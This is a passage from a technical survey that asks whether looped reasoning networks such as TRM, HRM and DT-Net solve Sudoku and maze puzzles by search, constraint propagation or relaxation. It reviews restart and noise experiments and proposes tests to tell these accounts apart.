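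The long run had no noise, so the comparison changes two things at once. A smaller test with 25 runs per puzzle helps to separate them. Adding noise only at the start gave 89.6%, nearly as much as adding it at every step (91.8%), while adding it only in the second half of the run gave 85.6%. Where a run starts therefore matters more than how much noise is added later.

*Resample the Answer* (2026) continued TRM runs that had failed. On Sudoku-Extreme, adding noise to the scratch memory at every step recovered no more puzzles than continuing without noise. On Pencil Puzzle Bench, continuing without noise recovered 15 of 96 failures, and adding noise recovered between 13 and 20 across the strengths tested. Replacing the answer state with a random one recovered 33.

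This suggests that a stuck run stays stuck because of its current answer. The network can often build a better answer once an outside program erases the current one, but it doesn't do so by itself, even when noise disturbs its computation. Rodrigues and Kang saw the same asymmetry in HRM, which was much better at rebuilding missing information than at rejecting false information. A network with a general way to retract failed commitments shouldn't depend this much on outside erasure.

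Noise within a single run can still help a network that trained with it. *Diffusion as a Training Curriculum for Timestep-Free Iterative Reasoning* found that, in runs of 400 steps, a network solved more puzzles with constant noise than with noise that fades. Under constant noise, the run keeps changing state until it reaches one that the noise can't dislodge, which is much like a series of restarts with no program to manage them.

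The split of the benefit between extra steps and restarts thus depends on the trained network. Krishna and colleagues' first two models solved most of the puzzles they had initially failed when they ran for more steps. EqR gained more from running for 64 steps than from its training changes. Sghaier and colleagues' TRM, however, often got stuck permanently. On one puzzle that it failed, 92 of 100 noisy runs stayed in the same region of a projected plot, and the other 8 reached the solution.

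### Where the search takes place

Like the program around the Lattice Deduction Transformer, a program that makes many runs and keeps one is searching. It compares complete attempts but discards each failed run, including any parts that were correct.

*Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) comes closer to ordinary backtracking search. In one of its tests, the network proposes up to eight guesses, each for a single Sudoku cell. The program tries each guess separately, assuming the digit and running the network to derive what follows. The full method repeats this over several levels. These steps would be unnecessary if the network already did them reliably inside its latent state.

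Each run in these methods is independent of the others, except that Corbett and colleagues' program copies some runs and deletes others. A gain from restarts therefore shows that the latent space has several basins, or at least several regions where a run can spend its whole budget, but it doesn't show that any single run compares candidates.

In the five-cell example, the relaxation that accepts only improvements got stuck with one conflict left. If it starts instead from A = 2, B = 3, C = 1, D = 3 and E = 3, there are two conflicts, and changing D to 4 removes both. Of the 32 ways to fill the cells, 8 are dead ends for this procedure. Repeating it from random fillings and keeping any legal result would solve the puzzle far more reliably, even though each run still accepts only improvements.

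Puzzles with several solutions provide some evidence of what happens inside a single run. Sghaier and colleagues trained a TRM to add queens to a board so that no queen attacks another, using only training boards that had one solution. On 16 × 16 test boards, its noisy runs usually began by returning the board unchanged and later settled on one solution. Different runs on the same board could settle on different solutions. Once a run had a valid solution, it kept that solution in 98.2% of cases, despite further noise.

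The median run first reached a valid solution at step 3 on boards with one solution, but at step 8 on boards with four more queens removed, which had a median of 118 solutions. As with Sudokus that have several solutions, this delay fits backtracking poorly. A network that weighs each square separately has to break a tie between solutions first, and until then most squares are most likely to be empty, which would explain why the boards don't change at the start. But the boards with more solutions also have more queens missing, so part of the delay may come from the extra work of placing them.

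## What do mazes show?

A network can find the shortest route through a maze by local propagation, without trying or retracting any route, so solving mazes does not by itself show search. Mazes seem a better place than Sudoku to look for search because a person with a pencil tries a corridor and, at a dead end, goes back to the last junction. Wang and colleagues thought HRM explored several routes at once and then dropped the bad ones. *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models* warns that crude heuristics can be enough to solve mazes, which makes them hard to tell apart from an internal search.

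### Two ways to solve a maze by propagation

The standard method for shortest routes is breadth-first search. Brown University's *Lec20 whiteboard* (2022) describes it as fanning out from the beginning of the maze and tracking many routes at once. Despite its name, breadth-first search can run as a purely local rule. The goal holds the number 0, every other open cell starts at infinity, and in each round all the other open cells apply

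d(c) = 1 + min over open neighbours n of d(n)

Here is a small constructed maze with the final distances, where a cell's neighbours are the cells above, below and beside it.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 8 (start) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Row 2 | wall | wall | 5 | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | wall | 2 |
| Row 4 | 7 | wall | 3 | wall | 1 |
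| Row 5 | 8 | wall | 2 | 1 | 0 (goal) |

In the first round, the two cells next to the goal change to 1. In the second, their neighbours change to 2, and in the eighth, the start changes to 8. Each cell receives its number once and keeps it. The route then runs from the start to the goal, moving each time to a neighbour whose number is one lower, until it reaches 0. A network that has to label the route cells can pass a mark along in the same way, which takes another eight rounds. *Neural network design for J function approximation in dynamic programming* describes this kind of rule as a natural fit for a recurrent network, because it relates only neighbouring squares.

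This procedure is not search in the narrow sense defined earlier, because it never assumes a route that it might later have to retract. Taking the minimum compares the ways out of a cell, but each number is true of the maze whichever route turns out to be shortest.

Dead-end filling is simpler still. In each round, it fills every open cell that has only one open neighbour left, except the start and the goal. On the same maze, it fills cells in these rounds:

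| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | start | route | route | round 2 | round 1 |
| Row 2 | wall | wall | route | wall | wall |
| Row 3 | round 3 | round 4 | route | wall | round 1 |
| Row 4 | round 2 | wall | route | wall | round 2 |
| Row 5 | round 1 | wall | route | route | goal |

After four rounds, only the route is left. The number of rounds depends on the longest side branch, which has four cells here, while distance propagation takes as many rounds as the route has steps. In a maze with a long route and short side branches, dead-end filling would therefore take fewer rounds than distance propagation.

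Filling finds the route here because the maze has no loops, so only one route connects any two cells. Suppose we open the wall in row 5, column 2. The long side branch now rejoins the route near the goal and forms a loop. Every cell on the loop always has at least two open neighbours, so filling stops after two rounds and leaves 14 cells, nine on the shortest route and five on a detour. Distance propagation still finds the shortest route, because the detour is four steps longer.

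### Small mazes in training, large mazes in tests

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) asked in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* whether recurrent networks learn a procedure that carries over to larger problems. They trained convolutional networks on 50,000 loop-free mazes of 9 × 9 squares and tested them on mazes of 13 × 13. In each iteration, the networks repeat the same block of four convolutional layers, each of which computes a pixel's new values from the 3 × 3 patch of pixels around it. Networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations and more than 70% when run for 25. Extra iterations brought no improvement on mazes of the training size.

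In one plotted run, the output showed two routes leaving one end of the maze after four iterations and only the correct route after seven. By the ninth, a few pixels had flipped and the answer was wrong again. The change from two routes to one could come from exploring alternatives or from half-finished filling, since filling leaves a wrong branch partly open until it reaches the branch's junction.

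In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) called this kind of decay overthinking and made two changes to prevent it. The first, recall, feeds the maze image back in at every iteration, as input injection does in HRM and TRM. The second, progressive loss, runs the network for a random number of iterations without gradients, then trains it to produce the solution after a further random number. The network therefore can't learn behaviour tied to a particular iteration.

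With both recall and progressive loss, networks trained on 9 × 9 mazes solved 97% of 59 × 59 mazes on average, compared with 83% without progressive loss. Without recall, they failed at this size. The networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes sized 201 × 201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

Bansal and colleagues then replaced a network's latent state after 50 iterations with the state from a different maze. Networks with recall returned to the solution of the maze in their input, which HRM largely fails to do after similar swaps. The networks with recall also recovered when their state was set to zero. Distance propagation would recover too, since the goal's 0 would spread outward again and correct the cells' numbers, but dead-end filling alone would not, because it never reopens a filled cell.

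### Harder mazes that defeat extra steps

In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) varied more than maze size. They tested two published networks, DT-Net from Bansal and colleagues and the path-independent PI-Net from Anil and colleagues. Both were trained only on loop-free 9 × 9 mazes whose start has a single exit.

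| Change to the mazes | DT-Net | PI-Net | Do more iterations help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, up to 99 × 99 | Solves all | Nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse above 59 × 59 | Yes |
| Start may have several exits (9 × 9) | Falls from 100% to 72% | Falls from 100% to 94% | No |
| Loops | Falls quickly | Nearly the same as DT-Net | No |

Extra steps therefore compensate for size but not for the other two changes. When the start cell has several exits, the mistakes are often in or right next to that cell, and accuracy drops further with each additional exit. These mazes are no harder for either procedure worked through above, so the networks apparently relied on a feature of their training mazes that neither procedure needs.

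The same tests show that a network's state reaching a fixed point is neither necessary nor sufficient for solving a maze. DT-Net solved every maze in the size test, although its state usually ended up alternating between two points, as it did on 98 of 100 mazes of 59 × 59. PI-Net always reached a fixed point but failed on some of the largest mazes.

### Did any network learn dead-end filling?

Every correct solver agrees with dead-end filling on a loop-free maze, so the informative cases are mazes with loops, where filling gives a specific wrong answer, the route with its loops still attached. Knutson and colleagues compared DT-Net and PI-Net with dead-end filling on about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. DT-Net's output matched filling's on 98.8% of them, including some where filling was wrong. PI-Net's outputs looked similar but often lacked pieces of the route, so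 they seldom matched exactly.

This is good evidence that DT-Net learned a form of constraint propagation. A dead end can't lie on any route, so filling it is a sound elimination even in a maze with loops. But the eliminations stop before the maze is solved, as naked and hidden singles do on a hard Sudoku. A solver that can search could then pick one arm of a loop and continue, but DT-Net's output stays the same however many more iterations it runs.

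A network whose outputs match the algorithm's may not take the same steps, and there is less evidence that it does. The blog post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* shows 40 iterations of a network of Bansal and colleagues' design on one 33 × 33 maze. It describes negative values that appear at the dead ends and spread along the corridors, stopping at each junction until all but one of the branches have filled. It also describes positive values spreading from the start and the goal. Such positive values might explain how these networks recover from a swapped state, which filling alone can't do. *NeuralSolver* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a later recurrent network, which appears to work inward from the dead ends in parallel. Both descriptions rest on reading plots by eye.

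Knutson and colleagues also trained new networks on mazes with loops. Opening just 1% of the walls in the training mazes raised overall accuracy sharply, especially for DT-Net. But as the training mazes gained more loops, the networks did worse on larger mazes, and their outputs no longer clearly matched any algorithm. Distance propagation works on mazes with loops and on larger mazes, so the networks evidently didn't learn a clean version of it. Getting networks trained on easy cases to solve hard ones remains an open problem, which *DART* (2026) attributes to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions.

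### How far information travels in one step

Local layers limit how quickly any of these procedures can finish. If information crosses at most r cells per step, a cell's answer after t steps can depend only on cells within a distance of r × t. If the correct answer depends on a cell D cells away, the network needs at least D / r steps.

Each square in the maze images is two pixels wide, so the four layers in Schwarzschild and colleagues' block carry information at most two squares per iteration. Convolutions pass information through walls, so six iterations are enough for it to cross a 13 × 13 maze in a straight line. A rule that follows the corridors can need many more, because a route in such a maze can have up to 96 steps and twenty iterations cover only about 40 squares of corridor. This may be why five more iterations helped so much.

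Schwarzschild and colleagues also tried dilated filters, which space out the pixels each layer reads, extending its reach without adding layers. At eight iterations, accuracy on the larger mazes rose from 23% to about 50%, although results varied by about eight points between training runs. One-pass networks of the same depth improved from 18% to 27%. Limited reach therefore seems to lower accuracy, but dilation also changes what a network learns in training.

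A network that follows corridors should need more steps as the corridors get longer, and their length can grow with the area of the maze. Bansal and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations on a 201 × 201 maze and 20,000 on an 801 × 801 maze, ten times as many for about four times the width. This is consistent with following corridors, but fewer iterations might have been enough.

Attention removes the reach limit, because every cell can read from every other cell in a single layer. If each cell stores its distance to all cells within 8 steps, combining these distances once extends the range to 16 steps. Starting from adjacent cells, a 128-step route takes seven such doublings instead of 128 single-step rounds. Nobody has shown that HRM or TRM does this, but a model that solves a maze in few iterations could still be using exact propagation.

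Miyanishi and Morimura's noise tests suggest that TRM uses long-range connections on mazes. When they disturbed one cell of the scratch memory, only 3.2% of the resulting change in that memory was within one cell of it along the route, close to the 2.6% expected by chance. For the answer state the share was 58%, although this includes the disturbed cell itself.

### TRM on Maze-Hard

Krishna and colleagues ran an attention TRM for 16 steps on 1,000 mazes from Maze-Hard:

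| Result | Mazes |
|---|---|
| Matches the target route at step 2 | 790 |
| Matches the target route at step 3 | 800 |
| Matches the target route at any step | 806 |
| Matches the target route at step 16 | 788 |
| Other valid route at step 16, equally short | 75 |
| Other valid route at step 16, longer | 116 |
| No valid route at step 16 | 21 |

This TRM does most of its solving in the first two steps. On mazes it updates its memory four times per cycle, so each step contains 15 network calls, or 30 layers. The target routes are all longer than 110 cells, so distance propagation that moves one cell per layer couldn't have reached the start within the 60 layers of two steps. Dead-end filling could have finished by then if the side branches were short. Miyanishi and Morimura likewise found that on mazes the latent states of both HRM and TRM change most sharply at the first step, and that the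 answer decoded after that step already contains much of the route.

Exact accuracy counts TRM's 191 valid routes that differ from the target as wrong. TRM solved 86.3% of the mazes if we accept the 75 of these that are as short as the target, and 97.9% if we accept any valid route. Cell accuracy is even more misleading. It averaged higher on the 21 invalid answers (97.5%) than on the 191 valid ones (96.8%), because a broken route can overlap the target more than a complete alternative does.

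When TRM's route is longer than the target, it is longer by 2.1 cells on average. Two routes between the same cells of a grid always differ in length by an even number of steps, so nearly all of these routes must take the smallest possible detour, which is two steps. Exact distance propagation would never return such a route. Dead-end filling can't explain TRM's answers either, because these mazes have alternative routes and filling would leave the loops in place. TRM may estimate distances imprecisely, or it may draw a rough route first and then connect the pieces, which would be closer to relaxation.

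### What an early plateau can tell us

On Maze-Hard, TRM matched two fewer targets at step 16 than at step 2, so the later steps leave almost no gain to explain. This is partly because the scoring doesn't count valid routes that differ from the target. Such routes make up most of the remaining answers when the share of matches levels off near 80%, and only 21 mazes lack a valid route. Krishna and colleagues stopped at step 16, so some of these 21 might have been solved later, but TRM's scratch memory was changing by only about 0.2% per step on them, compared with around 76% on unsolved Sudokus.

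Unlike the plateaus Ren and Liu saw in HRM's Sudoku runs, this one comes after most of the solutions have been found. It limits how much sequential work those solutions can have needed. A walk that moved one cell per layer and turned back at dead ends could not have finished in 60 layers, for the same reason that distance propagation at that speed could not. A search that follows many corridors in parallel, a propagation that uses attention to cover long distances, and a relaxation that settles within the first step would all produce the same flat curve, so the plateau doesn't rule out any of them.

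The curve also depends on how hard the test mazes are relative to the training mazes. With the same weights, Schwarzschild and colleagues' networks gained nothing from extra iterations on 9 × 9 mazes but a great deal on 13 × 13 mazes. The Maze-Hard test mazes are the same size as the training mazes, so a flat curve there may only mean that the number of iterations used in training was already more than enough.

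## Which experiments would separate the accounts?

An early plateau on mazes fits search, propagation and relaxation alike. So do four findings on Sudoku that researchers often cite in favour of one of them:

| Observation | Why it fits all three accounts |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy rises with more steps | Puzzles finish at different times whatever the procedure, and each late finish raises the average |
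| Harder puzzles take more steps | They may have longer chains of deductions, more wrong branches or slower routes to a stable state |
| Classifiers can read conflicts from the latent state | Any of the three could use conflicts, and the network may also encode them without using them |
| The state converges | Nothing is left to change after a complete deduction, a successful search or a finished relaxation |

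A better experiment changes something that affects one procedure but not the others. It also needs a positive control, a system that we know uses search, because a test that fails to detect search in that system can't rule it out in TRM.

### Two systems that do search

Language models that write out their search can serve as one control. Qin and colleagues trained small models on depth-first search traces for Sudoku and CountDown. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The traces came from a solver that solved 57% of 500,000 CountDown questions. A second set of models was trained on only the correct path from each trace. At test time, the trace-trained models wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens, while the solution-only models made many independent attempts and a program kept any correct one.

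At equal computation, the trace-trained models did worse on CountDown and better on Sudoku. Qin and colleagues attribute the difference to search depth, which is three moves in CountDown and 50 to 60 cells in Sudoku. When they stacked two CountDown problems to make the search deeper, the gap shrank and sometimes reversed. Adding ten digits to each Sudoku narrowed the gap there for the larger of two model sizes, but the results for the smaller were unclear.

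They also counted the wrong end points that each CountDown run visited before the right one. In the trace-trained model, this count correlated with the original solver's count on the same question. TRM's solving times do not correlate with *tdoku*'s backtracks in this way, but TRM never saw *tdoku*'s traces. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, the CountDown model solved nearly 70% of the questions, more than the solver it had learned from. It was still searching, but its mistakes matched the solver's less closely. A mismatch with one solver is therefore weak evidence against search.

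CountDown is the cleaner control because the Sudoku traces also contain deductions. Neither control keeps its search in a latent state, but Qin and colleagues came closer in one variant by removing the last search step from the written traces, so the model had to do that step internally. That model solved 124 of 200 test questions, compared with 102 for the model with full traces. An experimenter could remove more steps to move the search gradually out of the text and see at what point a proposed test stops detecting it.

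The other control joins a looped network to a conventional solver. *G-RRM* (Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues, 2026) uses a descendant of HRM and TRM that scores every digit for every cell. A backtracking program picks the empty cell with the fewest legal digits and tries them in the order of the network's scores. The program can still try every legal digit, so it always finds the solution eventually. The table compares this method with the same program using a fixed digit order on 9 × 9 boards. The network alone solves 91.1% of these boards. The times exclude the network's computation.

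| Measure | Fixed order | Network's order |
|---|---|---|
| Dead ends, median | 2,865 | 0 |
| Dead ends, 95th percentile | 24,792 | 5,166 |
| Dead ends, maximum | 192,185 | 555,689 |
| Median time, all boards (ms) | 20.5 | 0.6 |
| Median time, boards the network solves (ms) | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| Median time, boards the network fails (ms) | 41.5 | 42.6 |

The program is 33 times faster at the median, but nearly all of the speedup comes from boards where the network's answer was already right and the program only had to confirm it. On the other boards, the scores gave no significant gain. Bertram and colleagues attribute this to the network strongly favouring one digit in most cells even when it is wrong. That seems more like a false attractor than a stalled deduction, but they don't report how confident the network was. A good second choice could also come too late to help, because a depth-first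 program explores everything below a wrong digit before it tries the next one.

*G-RRM* is a useful control because we can log every guess and retraction. A valid test for search that uses only the boards, not the log, should come out positive for *G-RRM* and negative for a program that only fills in naked and hidden singles.

### Boards that separate depth from guessing

Hard boards tend to have both long chains of deductions and many wrong branches, so solving times on ordinary test sets can't tell us which one matters. Chain depth doesn't fully separate them either, because it includes the revealed digits. An experimenter could record two numbers for each board instead: f, the rounds of forced moves, and w, the wrong digits that a backtracking solver tries. After choosing boards on which f and w vary independently, with the number of givens held constant, we could fit

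T = α + βf + γw

where T is the step at which the network solves the board. Under propagation, β should be positive and γ close to zero. Under search, γ should be positive as well. Relaxation can also give a positive β, as Salvatori and Forasassi's network shows. To separate it from propagation, the boards would also have to vary in how many wrong grids have only one or two conflicts, since such grids can trap a relaxation but shouldn't affect sound deductions. Unsolved boards have to stay in the analysis as times longer than the run, or the deepest boards will drop out.

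The main confound is that w depends on the solver's rules, as the XY-wing showed in the five-cell example. We could compute f and w under several sets of rules, but with enough sets one of them will fit by chance. The experimenter should therefore choose the sets in advance and check the best-fitting one on new boards.

Relabelling gives a tighter comparison because it can change w without changing f. In the five-cell example, a solver that starts with D and tries the lower digit first writes the wrong 3. If we swap 3 and 4 throughout the puzzle, the same solver gets D right on its first try, and the forced moves stay the same. If a network searches in a fixed digit order, it should be faster on relabelled copies where the correct digits are low. Relaxation could also take different times on different copies, but the differences would not consistently follow digit order.

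A network might order its trials by its own preferences instead of by the digits' names. *G-RRM* suggests how to allow for this. We could take the network's scores after its first step, give them to the backtracking program, and count the dead ends. If the network also takes longer on the copies with more dead ends, that would be much better evidence of search than a correlation with *tdoku*. The networks' training data include relabelled puzzles, so the differences between copies may be small.

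### A false digit and what follows from it

To test for retraction, an experimenter has to create a commitment, let its consequences form and then remove its support. Rodrigues and Kang swapped in another puzzle's whole state in HRM, which is too coarse for this test. A gentler method is to use input injection to give the network the puzzle with one false extra clue for a few steps, then restore the original puzzle and let the run continue from its current state. Because the network produces the false consequences itself, this state should be less foreign to it than a swapped-in one.

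In the five-cell example, a false 3 in D leads to 1 in B, 2 in E and 4 in C. The accounts differ in what happens after the clue disappears:

| Procedure | After the false clue disappears |
|---|---|
| Backtracking search | D, B, C and E lose their digits, while F and G keep theirs |
| Propagation with stored candidate lists | The false digits stay, because nothing restores a removed candidate |
| Propagation that starts again from the clues | All derived digits go, including those in F and G |
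| Message passing | The change spreads outward from D as each cell's evidence shifts |
| Relaxation that accepts only improvements | The false digits stay, with one conflict left |

The last row is the local minimum described earlier, so noise might free the relaxation but wouldn't restore a deleted candidate. A simple score separates selective withdrawal from a complete reset:

S = (share of dependent digits withdrawn) − (share of independent digits withdrawn)

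S is 1 for backtracking, and 0 both for a network that keeps everything and for one that erases everything.

Message passing could also score well, because removing the clue takes away the support for B, C and E but not for F and G. The order in which the solver withdraws digits should help distinguish message passing from search. Suppose the false digit has a chain of ten consequences, each following from the one before. Under message passing, the correction has to travel along the chain from the false digit. A solver that undoes its moves one at a time starts with the last consequence, and a solver that restores a saved copy of the board removes all ten at once.

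This order may be invisible in HRM or TRM, where one step passes through enough layers to undo a whole chain. Palm and colleagues' recurrent relational network would be a better starting point because it exchanges messages once per step and has a trained readout after each exchange. A correct temporary clue would be a useful comparison. If digits also disappear after that clue is removed, the network is reacting to the change of input and not to a contradiction.

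### Boards with exactly two answers

We can give a Sudoku with one solution a second one by removing clues until two digits can swap places in four cells. The four cells lie in two rows, two columns and two boxes, and form the same pattern as the empty 2 × 2 grid. The rest of the board has only one legal filling.

Sound propagation fills everything else and stops at these four cells. If the decoder picked a digit for each cell independently, it would produce a legal board in 2 cases out of 16, or 12.5%. With n tied cells the chance is 2^(1−n), which is 3.1% for six cells. A search that works out whole answers would keep the cells consistent however many there are. We should therefore measure how often the cells are consistent when they first receive confident digits, and whether larger groups take more steps to become consistent.

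The size of a small nudge is also informative. Near a saddle, a relaxation magnifies an initial imbalance ε between the answers roughly as ε·e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth, so the time it needs to choose is about

t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(c/ε)

Here c is the imbalance at which the choice becomes visible. Each tenfold reduction in ε should add the same number of steps. In a search, a nudge could decide which digit the network tries first, but a smaller nudge shouldn't delay the trial. Belief propagation can have the same kind of instability as relaxation, so this test can distinguish search from either of them but can't distinguish belief propagation from relaxation.

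A trained network usually favors one of the two answers already, so the experimenter would first have to find the nudge that balances them and then measure ε from there. Training is a bigger problem, since a network might fail on boards with two answers only because they are unfamiliar. The experimenter should therefore train it on boards with one answer and boards with two, using a loss that accepts either answer when there are two.

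### Exchanging the evidence for two digits

Another intervention changes the evidence in a single cell. Suppose the network's state still allows both 3 and 4 in cell D, with more evidence for 3. We swap the evidence for the two digits and watch the other cells. If the network has already computed what follows from each digit, the dependent cells should switch together, including the distant ones. If it only passes messages, D's neighbours should change first and the others later. Under relaxation, we would expect a threshold below which a partial swap fades and above which the whole board moves toward a different stable answer.

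In HRM or TRM, the experimenter has to estimate where the evidence is. One way is to find a direction w of length one that separates states with a 3 from states with a 4, and reflect D's state z about the midpoint m between the two groups:

z ← z − 2((z − m) · w)w

The risk is that w captures only part of the evidence, the same problem that weakened Rodrigues and Kang's removals.

The network in *G-RRM* avoids this problem. Its state has a separate vector for each combination of cell and digit, and it processes all nine digits with the same weights, so we can exchange the vectors for 3 and 4 in cell D. We can also check the procedure by exchanging 3 and 4 everywhere in both the puzzle and the state. Because the digits share weights, this must give the same run with 3 and 4 swapped.

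Even after an exact exchange, D's neighbours may hold enough information to restore its old preference within a step. That quick return to 3 would look the same as a relaxation falling back into its basin. Repeating the exchange in D and its neighbours together would show how much the neighbours contribute.

### One long run against many short ones

Comparing one long run with many short ones at equal computation tests whether later steps build on earlier ones. Here is a constructed example with a total of 100 steps:

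| Procedure | One run of 100 steps | Ten runs of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Search through 100 candidates in random order, one per step, without repeats | 100% | 65% |
| A constant 1% chance of success at each step | 63% | 63% |
| A chain of 30 forced moves, one per step | 100% | 0% |
| Relaxation that settles within 10 steps and reaches the right answer from 40% of starts | 40% | 99% |

Restarting hurts the search because it erases the record of which candidates have failed. It also keeps the chain from finishing. It helps relaxation because each new start may land in a better basin.

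This design is the weakest of the five when used alone, because a win for short runs is compatible with search. Real searches don't always behave like the one in the table. Bertram and colleagues note that modern logic solvers restart regularly to escape unusually long runs, and keep what they have learned when they do. In Qin and colleagues' results, the models that were certainly searching did better than the comparison models on Sudoku but worse on CountDown. Those models were trained differently, however, whereas a test of TRM should use the same weights for the long run and the short ones.

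Salvatori and Forasassi made their network more accurate by running it on 1,024 relabelled copies of each board and keeping the answer with the highest confidence. On boards with a chain depth of at least 15, accuracy rose from 18% to 87%, and from 45% to 95% in the version that works in stages. Relabelling doesn't change chain depth, so depth can't explain why the network solves one copy of a board and fails on another. But running all the copies took 1,024 times as much computation as a single run of the same length, and we don't know how accurate a single run would have been with that much computation.

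A fair comparison would use the same kind of noise in the long and short runs and count a puzzle as solved if any run finds a legal board. Otherwise, differences in the noise or in the method of choosing an answer could determine the result. The comparison should also include short runs of several lengths, because a 16-step run can't finish a puzzle that needs 40 steps, however many times we repeat it.

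### What the solving times already show

Krishna and colleagues' long runs allow a rough test of the constant-chance account. The calculations below are our own arithmetic, based on their published counts. By step 512, their first attention model had solved 283 of the 408 puzzles still open at step 16, half of them within 46 steps, by step 62. If every unsolved puzzle had the same chance p of being solved at each step, then

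(1 − p)^46 = ½, which gives p ≈ 1.5%

This 1.5% chance per step would put the quartiles of the late solving times near steps 35 and 108. The observed quartiles are 33 and 130, so the fit is fairly good for the lower quartile and poorer for the upper. But the same chance would leave only (1 − 0.015)^496 of the puzzles unsolved at step 512. This is less than 0.1%, or less than one puzzle, while 125 were still unsolved.

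So either some runs are trapped or the chance of being solved at each step differs between puzzles. The table compares both possibilities with the observed number of late solutions. In the trapped version, 125 puzzles have no chance and the other 283 each have a 1.5% chance per step. In the varied version, no puzzle is trapped, and the share still unsolved n steps after step 16 is (1 + n/21.4)^(−0.37). This formula holds if the chances per step follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 1.7% and a median of about 0.6%.

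| Solved after step 16 and by step | Observed | Same chance for all | Some trapped | Varied chances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 68 | 87 | 61 | 76 |
| 62 | 142 | 204 | 142 | 142 |
| 130 | 212 | 335 | 232 | 202 |
| 512 | 283 | 408 | 283 | 283 |

We chose the last two columns to match the observations at steps 62 and 512, so only the other two rows test them. Neither column is clearly better. The MLP variant's results give some reason to doubt that even the puzzles it eventually solved all had the same chance of being solved at each step. If they did, its median late solution at step 43 would imply a 2.5% chance per step and an upper quartile near step 70, but the observed upper quartile is step 100. A mixture of some trapped runs and some slow ones would fit both models.

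None of this shows that a network depends on a chance event to solve a puzzle. Each puzzle could have its own fixed solving time, determined by its chain of deductions, and those times could happen to have this distribution. Krishna and colleagues ran each puzzle only once per trained model, so their data can't distinguish variation between puzzles from variation between runs.

Repeated runs of the same puzzle could, if each continues from a slightly altered state at step 16. For each puzzle, we would then compare the standard deviation of the remaining time with its mean:

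| What determines the remaining time | Standard deviation divided by mean |
|---|---|
| A fixed chain of deductions | 0 |
| k random waits of equal average length, one after another | 1/√k |
| A search through many equally likely candidates, without repeats | 0.58 |
| A constant chance at each step | 1 |

Values near 0 would favour propagation, though Lai and colleagues' results on neighbouring starting points suggest that the ratio won't be 0 for TRM. Values near 1 would favour random waiting, but either a relaxation that wanders between basins or a search that keeps no record of its failures could produce them. Wrong branches of very unequal size would also move the ratio for a systematic search away from 0.58.

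Repeats would help most on the 125 puzzles that the attention model never solved. If a run was trapped, some of its repeats should escape and solve the puzzle fairly soon, while others should never solve it. If the puzzle instead has a low chance of being solved at each step, the solutions should be few and spread over the whole run. Krishna and colleagues' analysis of 1,000 puzzles took 91.5 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, 100 repeats of all 408 unfinished puzzles would take about 62 hours.
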